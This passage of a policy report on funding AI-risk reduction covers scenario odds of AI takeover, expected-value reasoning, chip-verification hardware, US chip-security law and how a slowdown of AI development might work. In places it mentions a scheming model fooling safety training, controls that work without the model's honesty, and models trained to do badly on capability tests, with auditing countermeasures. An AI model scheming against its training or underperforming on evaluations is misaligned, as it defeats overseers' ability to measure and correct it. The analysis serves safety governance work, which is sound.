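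That comparison shows where the risk is, and a funder also needs to know how much of it a dollar can remove. Plan E has the highest risk, but safety research does little good there because hardly anyone would use it. For that case Greenblatt recommends trying to increase political will, which changes the probabilities of the scenarios rather than the risk within each one. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.68 points if the risks stayed at 75 and 7 percent, almost seven times the benefit of the first $100 million in the example above. The true figure is probably lower, because worlds that reach an international agreement on their own may also be safer for other reasons, such as having more cautious companies, and a campaign that wins a reluctant agreement would not bring those about.

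### How likely the plans are

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. It does not predict that this will happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) collects the odds that five *AI 2040* authors gave. It also includes estimates by one of them, Eli Lifland, of how each plan would turn out if someone attempted it from early 2029.

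| Plan | Odds that it happens (range across five authors) | Chance of AI takeover if it does (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 28% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and use the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 55% |
| C: leading company gives up some of its lead | 10–20% | 60% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% |

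Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Plan S would halt frontier development for at least a few years, and its odds are included under "other." The plan letters only roughly match Greenblatt's earlier ones. Here, Plan D covers any near-full-speed race in which developers devote at least 1 percent of their resources to safety. If they devote less, it counts as Plan E.

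All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Thomas Larsen gives it 50 percent, Daniel Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. They disagree much more about what would follow. Kokotajlo thinks takeover is 90 percent likely under Plan D, twice Greenblatt's figure. So two people can nearly agree on how likely a scenario is and still want to spend money differently. Money should go towards avoiding a race if the race is nearly hopeless, but research that companies can use during it looks much better if the odds are close to even.

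The odds of Plan A matter most to anyone paying for tools that would be used only under a treaty, and they are among the least certain. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in late July 2026, gives the authors' range as 5–20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", while the supplement Hamamoto consulted in October gives 3–15 percent. Work that helps only under Plan A is worth nearly seven times as much at 20 percent as at 3 percent. The value of work for Plan D varies only by a factor of two across the authors' range.

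Kokotajlo revised his odds at the end of July, after more than 1,200 AI company employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi, he became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Kokotajlo attributed the change largely to the letter, but also to other evidence from the previous two months, and stressed that the numbers were only guesses. On 3 August, he told Lawfare that the employees' message was, in short, "How about not plan D?", and that racing as fast as possible had been more or less the companies' stated intention until recently.

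A change in the odds most affects the value of specialised work in unlikely scenarios. Suppose a forecaster lowers the probability of Plan D from 30 to 25 percent and raises that of Plan A from 5 to 10 percent. Work that helps only under Plan A doubles in value, while work that helps only under Plan D loses a sixth of its value. A funder who last checked the odds a year ago could therefore be badly wrong about the value of treaty tools and about right on everything else. But part of any change may come from how the plans are defined. thezvi points out that the split between Plans C and D depends on how small a slowdown still counts as one.

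### Work that helps in many scenarios

Some projects reduce risk a little in almost every scenario. Let b be the risk that such a project removes in each of a group of scenarios with total probability P, and s the risk that a specialised project removes in one scenario with probability p. At equal cost, the general project is better when

**b × P > s × p**

The specialised project in the first example removed 2 points in a scenario with a 5 percent probability, an expected reduction of 0.10 points. A general project that works in scenarios with a combined probability of 90 percent would beat it by removing a little over 0.11 points in each.

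Uncertainty about the odds favours general work only if the funder can learn more before specialising. If a funder thinks a scenario's probability is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent, and must decide now, the specialised project is worth the same on average as if the probability were certainly 5 percent. A funder who can wait can pay for general work now and specialise once it is clearer which scenario is coming, provided the specialised work does not take too long. In *AI 2040*, the United States chooses its path in 2029. Funders could leave software or staff training until then, but work on a new chip design would have to start earlier.

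The near-term measures that the AI Futures Project recommends are mostly general in this sense. Public reporting by AI companies, more technical staff in government and a record of where AI chips are would all help with domestic regulation, a treaty or a complete halt. Research plans can be general too. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their technical plan for a responsible company in a Plan C world, then added notes on which decisions should change if events turn out differently.

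Like mixed work, general work is more likely to get money from someone else anyway. A measure mild enough to be useful in every scenario may also be too weak for the worst one.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for building the same variety into each plan, so that it still works if some of its conditions fail. Google, for example, combines training meant to prevent a model from pursuing the wrong aims with outside controls meant to limit the damage if it does so anyway. If a plan has three parts, each with an independent 50 percent chance of working, it succeeds 12.5 percent of the time when it needs all three and 87.5 percent of the time when any one is enough.

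The second figure is correct only if the parts fail independently. If the parts all rest on the same assumption and work or fail together, the plan succeeds 50 percent of the time, however many parts it needs. A second training method adds little protection if a scheming model could fool it in the same way as the first. Controls that do not rely on the model's honesty are a more useful second defence because they can still work when training has failed.

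### When the scenario decides who can use the work

The scenarios differ in how much safety research would be done once they arrive. Lifland estimates a total of 200 researcher-years under Plan D and one million under Plan A. If a donor pays for ten researcher-years in advance, that adds 5 percent to the total under Plan D and 0.001 percent under Plan A. So the scenario with the most political will is usually a poor reason to fund research early, since governments could later pay for far more of it. The exception is anything that has to exist before an agreement is possible, such as a trusted way to inspect chips, because Plan A's billions would come too late to pay for it.

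Under Plan D, help is scarce, but companies are also rarely willing to use the results. Suppose a safety method reduces risk by 10 points but uses a tenth of a company's computing power. Companies might have a 90 percent chance of using it in a cooperative scenario, which has a 5 percent probability, but only a 2 percent chance in a race, which has a 45 percent probability. The expected reduction is then 0.45 points from the cooperative scenario and 0.09 from the race, or 0.54 in total.

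Now suppose a cheap method removes only 2 points but has a 50 percent chance of use in the race and the same 90 percent chance in the cooperative scenario. It also removes 0.54 points in total, mostly in the race. A funder who compared the two methods only on technical merit would think the first was five times better.

This correlation is also the best argument for Greenblatt's attention to company staff. In a race, only a few employees can use a method, and they have little time and computing power, so work aimed at Plans C and D has to suit them.

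### Spending that will probably achieve nothing

Winter and Bullock argue that a 5 percent chance of making a difference is enough to justify spending on the capacity to regulate AI.

A programme with a 5 percent chance of success needs a benefit of at least 20 times its cost to break even on average. If it costs $1 billion and success would avert $30 billion in damage, its expected net value is $500 million. But this doesn't justify unlimited spending, because doubling the budget to $2 billion without raising the chance or the benefit would produce an expected loss of $500 million. Each additional dollar has to increase the chance of success or the size of the benefit, and by more than it would elsewhere.

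A deeper worry is that this reasoning could justify almost anything. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which develops an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is very unlikely to keep his word, so the mugger raises the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. He can do this easily because he only has to make a bigger promise. In the same way, an advocate could defend any project, however unlikely to work, by claiming that enough future lives depend on it.

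Fanaticism, in philosophy, is preferring a tiny chance of a large enough benefit to a certain, modest one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show how hard it is to avoid. Most people would give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99 percent chance of saving a million. They would presumably also accept a further 1 percent reduction in that chance for another thousandfold increase in lives saved, and so on. Each exchange looks reasonable, but after about 2,060 of them the chance of saving anyone is one in a billion.

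Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive results:

- **Recklessness.** The final gamble really is better than saving 1,000 people for certain.
- **Timidity.** At some step, it is right to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability.
- **Intransitivity.** Each gamble is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first.

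Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. People who reject it must sometimes let a tiny difference in probability outweigh any difference in value. Their choices may also have to depend on facts that seem irrelevant, such as how well life went for people in a distant ancient civilisation whom nobody can now affect.

Bradley Monton argues the opposite in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because someone who always maximizes expected value could end up destitute from betting on prizes they never win. People live only once, so they cannot count on gains and losses averaging out.

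Monton's rule works poorly for actions whose effects add up. In the first example, $100 million reduced the total risk by 0.10 percentage points, which is a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If a thousand donors gave $100,000 each, each would have only about a 1 in 1 million chance of making the difference. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, they would all refuse, although their combined chance would be about 100 times the threshold. A sensible version of the rule would have to apply to the whole programme, but nobody has a clear way to decide where one programme ends and the next begins.

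The dispute matters less for a 5 percent scenario. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, and Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Five percent is far above both, and so is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a whole programme prevents a catastrophe. Even a one-in-a-billion chance is above Monton's threshold, so his rule would block Pascal's mugging only in the most extreme cases.

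A better reason to treat 5 percent and one in a billion differently is that the case for funding the one-in-a-billion chance depends much more on the size of the claimed benefit. Suppose a $100 million programme addresses a scenario that has a 5 percent chance of occurring and would kill everyone alive. To match the best global health charities, at $5,000 per life, the programme would have to lower the risk within that scenario by 0.005 percentage points. That may be hard to achieve, but the calculation doesn't rely on counting future generations. A programme with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would save eight of today's 8 billion people in expectation, which is worth $40,000 at the same price per life. If the funder also counts 10 quadrillion possible future people, the figure rises to $50 billion, almost all of which comes from an assumption nobody can check.

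Tiny probabilities are also harder to estimate. A forecaster who says 5 percent might be wrong by a factor of five, as the range given for Plan A suggests. Someone who says one in a billion could be wrong by a factor of a million, or wrong about whether the project helps at all. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a two-in-a-billion chance of causing one does more harm than good in expectation, and no realistic amount of evidence would let a funder distinguish it from a project that helps.

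Winter and Bullock's argument is therefore not a case of Pascal's mugging, as long as the 5 percent is a genuine estimate. The danger is that someone may write "5 percent" to mean only "small" when the true figure is far lower. A funder can guard against this by listing the steps needed for the work to make a difference and multiplying their probabilities. Four steps with a 50 percent chance each give about 6 percent, while four with a 10 percent chance each give 1 in 10,000.

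### Dividing money among worldviews

A funder can rank projects by expected value only if it can measure their benefits on one scale. People who disagree about whether future generations count, or how much an animal's suffering matters, don't share such a scale. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, proposed instead that a funder set aside substantial money for each worldview (a set of values and assumptions) it finds plausible, then look for the best projects by that worldview's standards.

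Karnofsky's reasons for dividing money among worldviews include diminishing returns, which the allocation rule also reflects, and the value of building expertise in several fields in case the funder later changes its mind. He also thinks it would be unfair to give one worldview the whole budget merely because its supporters claim the largest stakes. A funder that allots 30 percent of its budget to a worldview focused on the far future can lose at most that 30 percent to a Pascalian argument, however many future lives are said to be at stake.

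Giving each adviser a separate budget suits disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts. If two advisers put the odds of an international slowdown at 3 and 15 percent, the funder can average them and apply the allocation rule. But if one adviser counts only people alive today and the other counts all future generations, an average of their valuations would depend almost entirely on the second adviser's much larger numbers.

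The main criticism is that the shares are arbitrary. If three worldviews get equal shares, one concerned with the far future gets a third of the money. If someone splits that worldview into two versions that differ over population ethics, the two together get half, although nothing about the world has changed. Weighting the shares by how plausible each worldview seems would solve this problem, but the funder would still knowingly pass up projects that are better by its own best guess.

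A funder with separate budgets for different worldviews can also miss projects that serve more than one. Suppose a health budget and an AI budget each have $1 million. The first could save 200 lives through health charities, and the second could buy 100 units of long-term safety. A pandemic detection network would cost $1 million per region, and in each region it would save 150 lives and provide 70 units of safety. Neither budget would go to the network if spent separately, because each has a better option by its own standard. But pooling the money to cover two regions would save 300 lives and provide 140 units of safety, compared with 200 lives and 100 units if the budgets were spent separately. The funder therefore needs a way to split the cost of such projects between budgets. This is most likely to matter for AI safety work that has some benefit now and more in a crisis.

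## Chips that can verify how they are used

Export officials need hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) that show where a chip is, while treaty inspectors would mostly need HEMs that show what it has computed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already offers a basic form of location checking, but mechanisms for proving what a chip has computed exist mainly as designs.

### Proving where a chip is

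A chip could work out its position from satellite signals, but its owner could feed it false ones. Longview Philanthropy considers timing more promising. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A check could work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature.
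2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server confirms the signature and measures the delay. An answer within 5 milliseconds puts the chip at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back.
5. Servers elsewhere repeat the test to narrow down the location.

An owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away. If someone smuggled a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for its answer through fibre. The smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and copy it to a computer in Singapore, which could answer in the chip's place. In 2025 Longview listed key extraction among the attacks that researchers still had to assess. The prototype it described also relied on the ordinary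 processor in the AI chip's server to sign answers, and Longview wanted the AI chip to sign them instead.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two neighbouring data centres. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a chip in Malaysia without the chip ever moving.

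### Proving what a chip has computed

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model without a licence. By combining several designs that Longview Philanthropy describes, a chip could enforce the limit as follows:

1. A secure processor next to the main one counts the chip's operations and records which other chips it exchanges data with.
2. Before a large job starts, the secure processor checks whether the job is within the limit or has a licence with a valid signature.
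3. If the job fails both tests, the chip slows down or refuses to run it.
4. If the job passes, the chip runs it and signs a short statement of how much computing it used. The statement leaves out the code, the data and the finished model.
5. The other government checks the signature.

Counting operations on each chip separately would not be enough. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they pass the limit in under 12 days, though each has done only 10²¹. The mechanism therefore has to track the fast connections that chips need to train a large model together. A simpler design lets each chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of others, which limits the size of the cluster.

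Longview also wanted to fund sensors that infer what chips are doing from their power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions. These could go into existing data centres, and a government that distrusts a foreign-made processor could build the sensors itself.

### Rules that can change after the chip is made

A chip that can only count operations would be of little use if negotiators agreed on something else, such as mandatory safety tests during training. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is meant to solve this problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), a call for proposals on behalf of several donors, describes its main parts.

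A secure processor would check every instruction against the current rules before it reached the main processor. The fund compares this job to that of a "firmware lawyer". To change the rules, the parties to an agreement would sign and broadcast a new version, which the chips would accept only with the required signatures. A sealed enclosure with its own power source would detect attempts to break in, even with the chip unplugged, and disable the chip.

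The fund wants the enclosure to make break-ins too expensive to repeat across the tens of thousands of chips that frontier training requires, though it does not expect to stop a determined government from breaking into a single chip. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000, half of all attempts destroy the chip, and a chip is worth $30,000. A government that wanted 20,000 unlocked chips would have to start with 40,000, spend $400 million on the attempts, and lose $600 million worth of chips.

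A software flaw would invalidate this calculation, because an attacker who found one could unlock every chip for little more than the cost of unlocking the first. Hardware faults can be worse, since the manufacturer may be unable to fix them in chips it has already sold. Longview was particularly interested in paying teams to look for such faults.

### What exists in late 2026

| Mechanism | Stage |
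|---|---|
| Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Independent location checks based on timing | Prototype by 2025 |
| Licences that a chip needs to run at full speed | Published designs; Longview sought prototypes in 2025 |
| Proof of what a chip has computed | Published designs |
| Complete flexHEG | Design; donors began funding work on its parts in 2024 |

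On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date. The tool judges chips' location from data the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News adds that only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips support the signed reports the tool relies on, and that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location.

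The flexHEG is much further from use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund rated most of the necessary components at 2 to 4 on the nine-step scale engineers use for a technology's maturity, between an idea and a laboratory test. It wanted to bring them to 6 or 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions, within 12 months. Longview Philanthropy was more cautious in 2025, estimating that a dedicated organisation would need two to three years to produce working flexHEGs.

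### Why build time matters so much

Even a finished design cannot verify anything until enough chips contain it. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of G each year, and from some date manufacturers fit every new chip with a HEM. After t years the stock is G^t times its original size, and only the original part lacks the mechanism. So

**fitted share = 1 − G^(−t)**

| Yearly growth in computing power (G) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
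|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3.5 | 71% | 92% | 98% |

Coverage rises quickly at any of these growth rates, but only after fitted chips go on sale. If a team began work on a flexHEG at the end of 2026 and took two to three years, it would finish between late 2028 and late 2029. With G at 2.5 and no delay for production, coverage would reach 84 percent in late 2030 at the earliest. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States chooses its path before then, in 2029.

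Delay also increases the amount of computing power that cannot be verified. The unfitted stock will be 6.25 times today's if fitting starts in two years, and almost 16 times if it starts in three. This is a good reason to pay extra for speed, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants it would often be interested in "trading money for speed".

The formula leaves out several things:

- **Old chips.** They eventually wear out, so the formula understates coverage in later years. But a high percentage can be misleading until they do. When 94 percent of computing power is fitted, the other 6 percent is still the whole original stock, and better training methods may let its owners do more with it than they could before.
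- **Manufacturers that don't take part.** If 30 percent of new computing power came from them, coverage after three years would be about 66 percent, not 94. Chinese chipmakers would have little reason to join before a treaty.
- **Retrofitting.** If owners could add the mechanism to half of the old stock, coverage after one year would rise from 60 to 80 percent. Longview preferred software updates and enclosures that fit existing Nvidia chips partly because they avoid the wait for a new design.

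An earlier example split a purchase into a slow part to buy now and a quick part to buy once a warning came. That only partly works for chips, because designing the verification mechanism and installing it are both slow. A philanthropy can pay for a prototype, but it cannot afford to install the mechanism in the world's new chips for years before a treaty exists. Someone else has to do that in the meantime, and export controls give them a reason to.

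### Who has paid, and why

In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $4.1 million in flexHEG grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, $1 million; and the investor Blake Borgeson, $0.4 million.

| Recipient | Recommended grant | Main donor |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | Tallinn |
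| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $778,000 | Tallinn |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $564,000 | Tallinn |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| TamperSec | $461,000 | Tallinn |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | Future of Life Institute |
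| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | $29,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | Future of Life Institute |

Three companies were to receive about three-quarters of the money. All of Tallinn's share went to them, while the Future of Life Institute supported only universities and non-profits.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund cited misuse, accidents and loss of control as reasons for its interest. It called the governance of AI "a crucial capacity for humanity to develop, and quickly". It also hoped that a working prototype would make governments and chipmakers more willing to adopt the technology. If a prototype does, the grants could raise both the chance that people use the tool (u in the earlier formula) and the chance that it works (s).

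The following year Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for work on a wider range of hardware-enabled mechanisms. When announcing the call, it said these could "enforce export controls, secure model weights, and verify compliance with international agreements". (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model.) Longview put the initial grant for starting an organisation to build flexHEGs at $2 million to $10 million, so that alone could have used up the whole budget. It also welcomed plans for a larger effort on tamper resistance, such as a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

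### From a pure bet to a mixed one

Almost all the value of the 2024 round depended on future agreements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said an advantage of the flexHEG was that governments would not need a central register of chips, a way to locate them or human inspectors. A year later, Longview put location checking first on its list of designs to fund and wanted a version that data centres could start using immediately.

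The change made the work useful to people who have no interest in a treaty, but not every grant serves both purposes. Servers that time a chip's answers help mostly with export controls. Secure key storage, protection against altered startup software and tamper-resistant enclosures would help with both export controls and a treaty, because neither an export official nor a treaty inspector can trust a signature if the chip's owner can steal the key. A donor who cares mainly about a treaty but wants some everyday benefit should favour these parts.

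The everyday benefit also counts for less if someone else is willing to pay for it. Suppose a $10 million project is worth $6 million for its possible use in a treaty and $8 million for export enforcement. The project is worth $4 million more than it costs if no one else would build the export tool, but $4 million less if Nvidia would have built it anyway. By late 2026 Nvidia was deploying its own location tool and Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. A donor's next dollar would probably do more good funding work on proving what chips compute, which still has no comparable commercial backer.

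### Chip-security law in the United States

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. The act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips sent abroad are either tracked by location or kept on an inventory, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Two other bills would also be attached, one barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and one restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

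The act might do less for HEMs than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and a choice of methods, including periodic on-site audits, so the department could comply without changing any chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that owners could hide smuggled chips before an inspection they expected, and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

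The same version called for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". If that wording is kept, the law would require only techniques that already work when it passes. That favours timing checks and audits over techniques still in the laboratory, so a prototype can gain a lot by being ready before lawmakers act.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes Foster's account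 more believable, although that tool is less demanding than a check designed to defeat a skilled smuggler.

Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD were still lobbying the White House in September to remove or soften export provisions in the defence bill. Two months later Nvidia said it looked forward to working with Congress against smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. At the same hearing Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier export bill, which, if correct, is more than donors put into the entire flexHEG round.

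Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring advanced chips to have a verified licence before they can connect. This would bring the law closer to the licensing designs Longview wanted to test and give chipmakers a reason to install technology that a treaty could use.

### Security, privacy, sales and control

No hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is likely to withstand every attack, but HEMs may not have to work alone. Longview Philanthropy suggests combining them with inspections, cameras and rules against moving chips or taking them offline. If a chip's own check would expose a violation 50 percent of the time and an inspection would expose it 40 percent of the time, and the two fail independently, together they would expose it 70 percent of the time. That might be enough to deter a state that wants to avoid being caught.

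Hidden backdoors are a harder problem. China might suspect that an American manufacturer had secretly built in a way to spy on its chips or shut them off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund proposes publishing the designs so that outsiders can audit them. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so inspectors would also need a way to examine finished chips. Longview acknowledged that backdoors could be a significant barrier to trust, yet it gave low priority to work on detecting them and offered to fund only surveys and position papers. That looks like a gap for a donor whose main aim is a treaty between rivals.

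Surveillance is a more immediate worry, since a tool that locates chips gives someone data about their owners. Longview wanted export checks to reveal which country a chip is in, but not its precise location. The flexHEG would go further, because the chip would receive rules but send nothing out without the owner's permission. It would apply only to data-centre chips, not personal devices. Fleet Intelligence offers weaker protection, because it supplies location data to cloud operators and, through audits, to the US government.

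Chipmakers also fear losing sales. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt made this case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), urging Congress to protect American technology without harming the chip industry. The objection is stronger against export bans than against verification. According to Faisal, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in one quarter of 2026, and a sales ban would cost it money directly. With a location check, Nvidia would lose sales to smugglers, which are already illegal, and to honest customers who would rather buy untracked chips elsewhere. Verification could even increase sales if it leads Congress to allow exports it would otherwise block.

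The most serious objection is that a government holding the keys to license chips around the world could also refuse licences, and so shut down another country's AI industry during a dispute. Thieves who stole the keys could do the same. Requiring several signatures reduces the danger. Suppose there are five key holders and each has a 5 percent chance of losing its key to a thief. If any one key can change the rules, thieves have about a 23 percent chance of gaining control. If changes need three keys, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, provided the thefts are independent.

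Splitting control over the chips makes the rules harder to misuse but also harder to update. If both the United States and China must sign every change, either can keep an outdated limit in force by refusing. They would have to decide in advance what happens when they disagree, such as whether the old rules continue or expire. If the chips stopped working when the rules expired, each side could shut down the other's chips by refusing to renew. If all limits lifted instead, a country could escape them by blocking a new agreement. Chip design can't settle this choice, so donors who want the hardware ready for a treaty also need to fund work on the terms under which rivals would accept it.

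## The ability to slow AI development

Chips that prove what they have computed would let two governments check each other during a slowdown. The governments would still have to decide when to start, who may give the order and when to stop. A complete pause capacity has six parts:

| Part | What exists in late 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Public scores that combine many AI tests | Private tests, and outside access to unreleased models |
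| Trigger | Companies' own danger thresholds | A threshold that binds several companies at once |
| Legal authority | No settled basis for ordering a halt | A clear power to stop training as well as releases |
| Verification | Outside evaluators inside some companies; designs for checking other countries | Evaluators at every company; equipment that rival governments trust |
| Plan for staff and computers | Arrangements that companies improvised in 2026 | Agreed limits on what the computers may do |
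| Rule for restarting | Conditions that companies set for themselves | A test that outsiders apply |

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for the whole package, or for most of its parts. The available figures are for time and computing power.

### How a slowdown could work

Four proposals come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas that the group worked out in about a week after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared:

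- **A pause.** Companies must use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which leaves none for training new ones.
- **Fixed shares.** Companies must use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers, for example, and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
- **An age limit.** Companies may use a model to help with AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
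- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors estimate the chance that a company will cause an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a monthly maximum.

The group would start with a pause as a stopgap, then move to fixed shares or an age limit. It considers a risk limit the best of the four if regulators run it well, but also the hardest to run.

The first two proposals also cover what companies would do with their computers during a slowdown. Companies could keep selling access to their models, so they would lose much less money than if they switched the machines off. They would have to agree not to cheat by buying AI-generated training data from another firm or by training on their customers' conversations. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that they complied.

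Regulators also can't reliably tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Publishing the safety research solves this problem, because a company that used its safety share to improve its products would pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

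In the group's example, which Gan also used, an 18-month race at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. A risk limit might lower that to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group calculates a limit of roughly 1 percent a month for each. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched development to 30 months, the limit would have to be nearer 0.6 percent. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

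### When to start, and on whose orders

A government could measure AI progress with a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Companies might then train their models to do badly on those tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by retraining a model on the tested tasks to see what it can do, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of cheating.

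The group proposes triggering a slowdown when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would clearly prefer to start slowing down now, while others think that would do about as much harm as good.

The group also believes that the US government could impose a slowdown today with almost no preparation, though some versions might need approval from Congress. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Congress took about 15 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial collapse, and that was one of the fast cases. A new agency then needs money and staff, and writing its rules takes another one to two years. If the process began at the end of 2026, the rule would arrive between late 2030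 and late 2032, after all of the group's median dates.

Both estimates could be right if the president used an existing power in an emergency and Congress wrote a proper law later. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the federal government enforces the limits, and courts might not uphold an improvised order. Legal authority therefore looks like the slowest part to build, and money alone won't speed it up much.

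### Slowing down with China or without it

A purely American slowdown can last only as long as the American lead. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and methods. An agreement with China could last years or even decades.

Plan A in *AI 2040*, the group's programme for such an agreement, adds several measures that a domestic slowdown doesn't need. Companies would publish all their AI research, which would make secret work easier to notice. Existing computers would get equipment that lets them run models but not train them. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's AI computers if the agreement collapsed. Otherwise, the many machines that had been doing other work could suddenly power a very fast race.

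If two governments had to stop AI development without preparing, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips, since neither could check what the other's chips were doing. Preparation can therefore reduce the cost of a slowdown as well as make one possible. In the earlier invented example, acting cost $20 billion, and the capacity to slow down lost $0.19 billion on average when leaders used it imperfectly. If better equipment halved the cost of acting by letting the computers keep serving customers, the capacity would gain about $0.16 billion.

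Some of this equipment exists in simple forms, such as devices that monitor the traffic between computers. The AI Futures Project wants versions that a foreign government couldn't defeat, and a way to deal with "dark compute", meaning chips that inspectors don't know about.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

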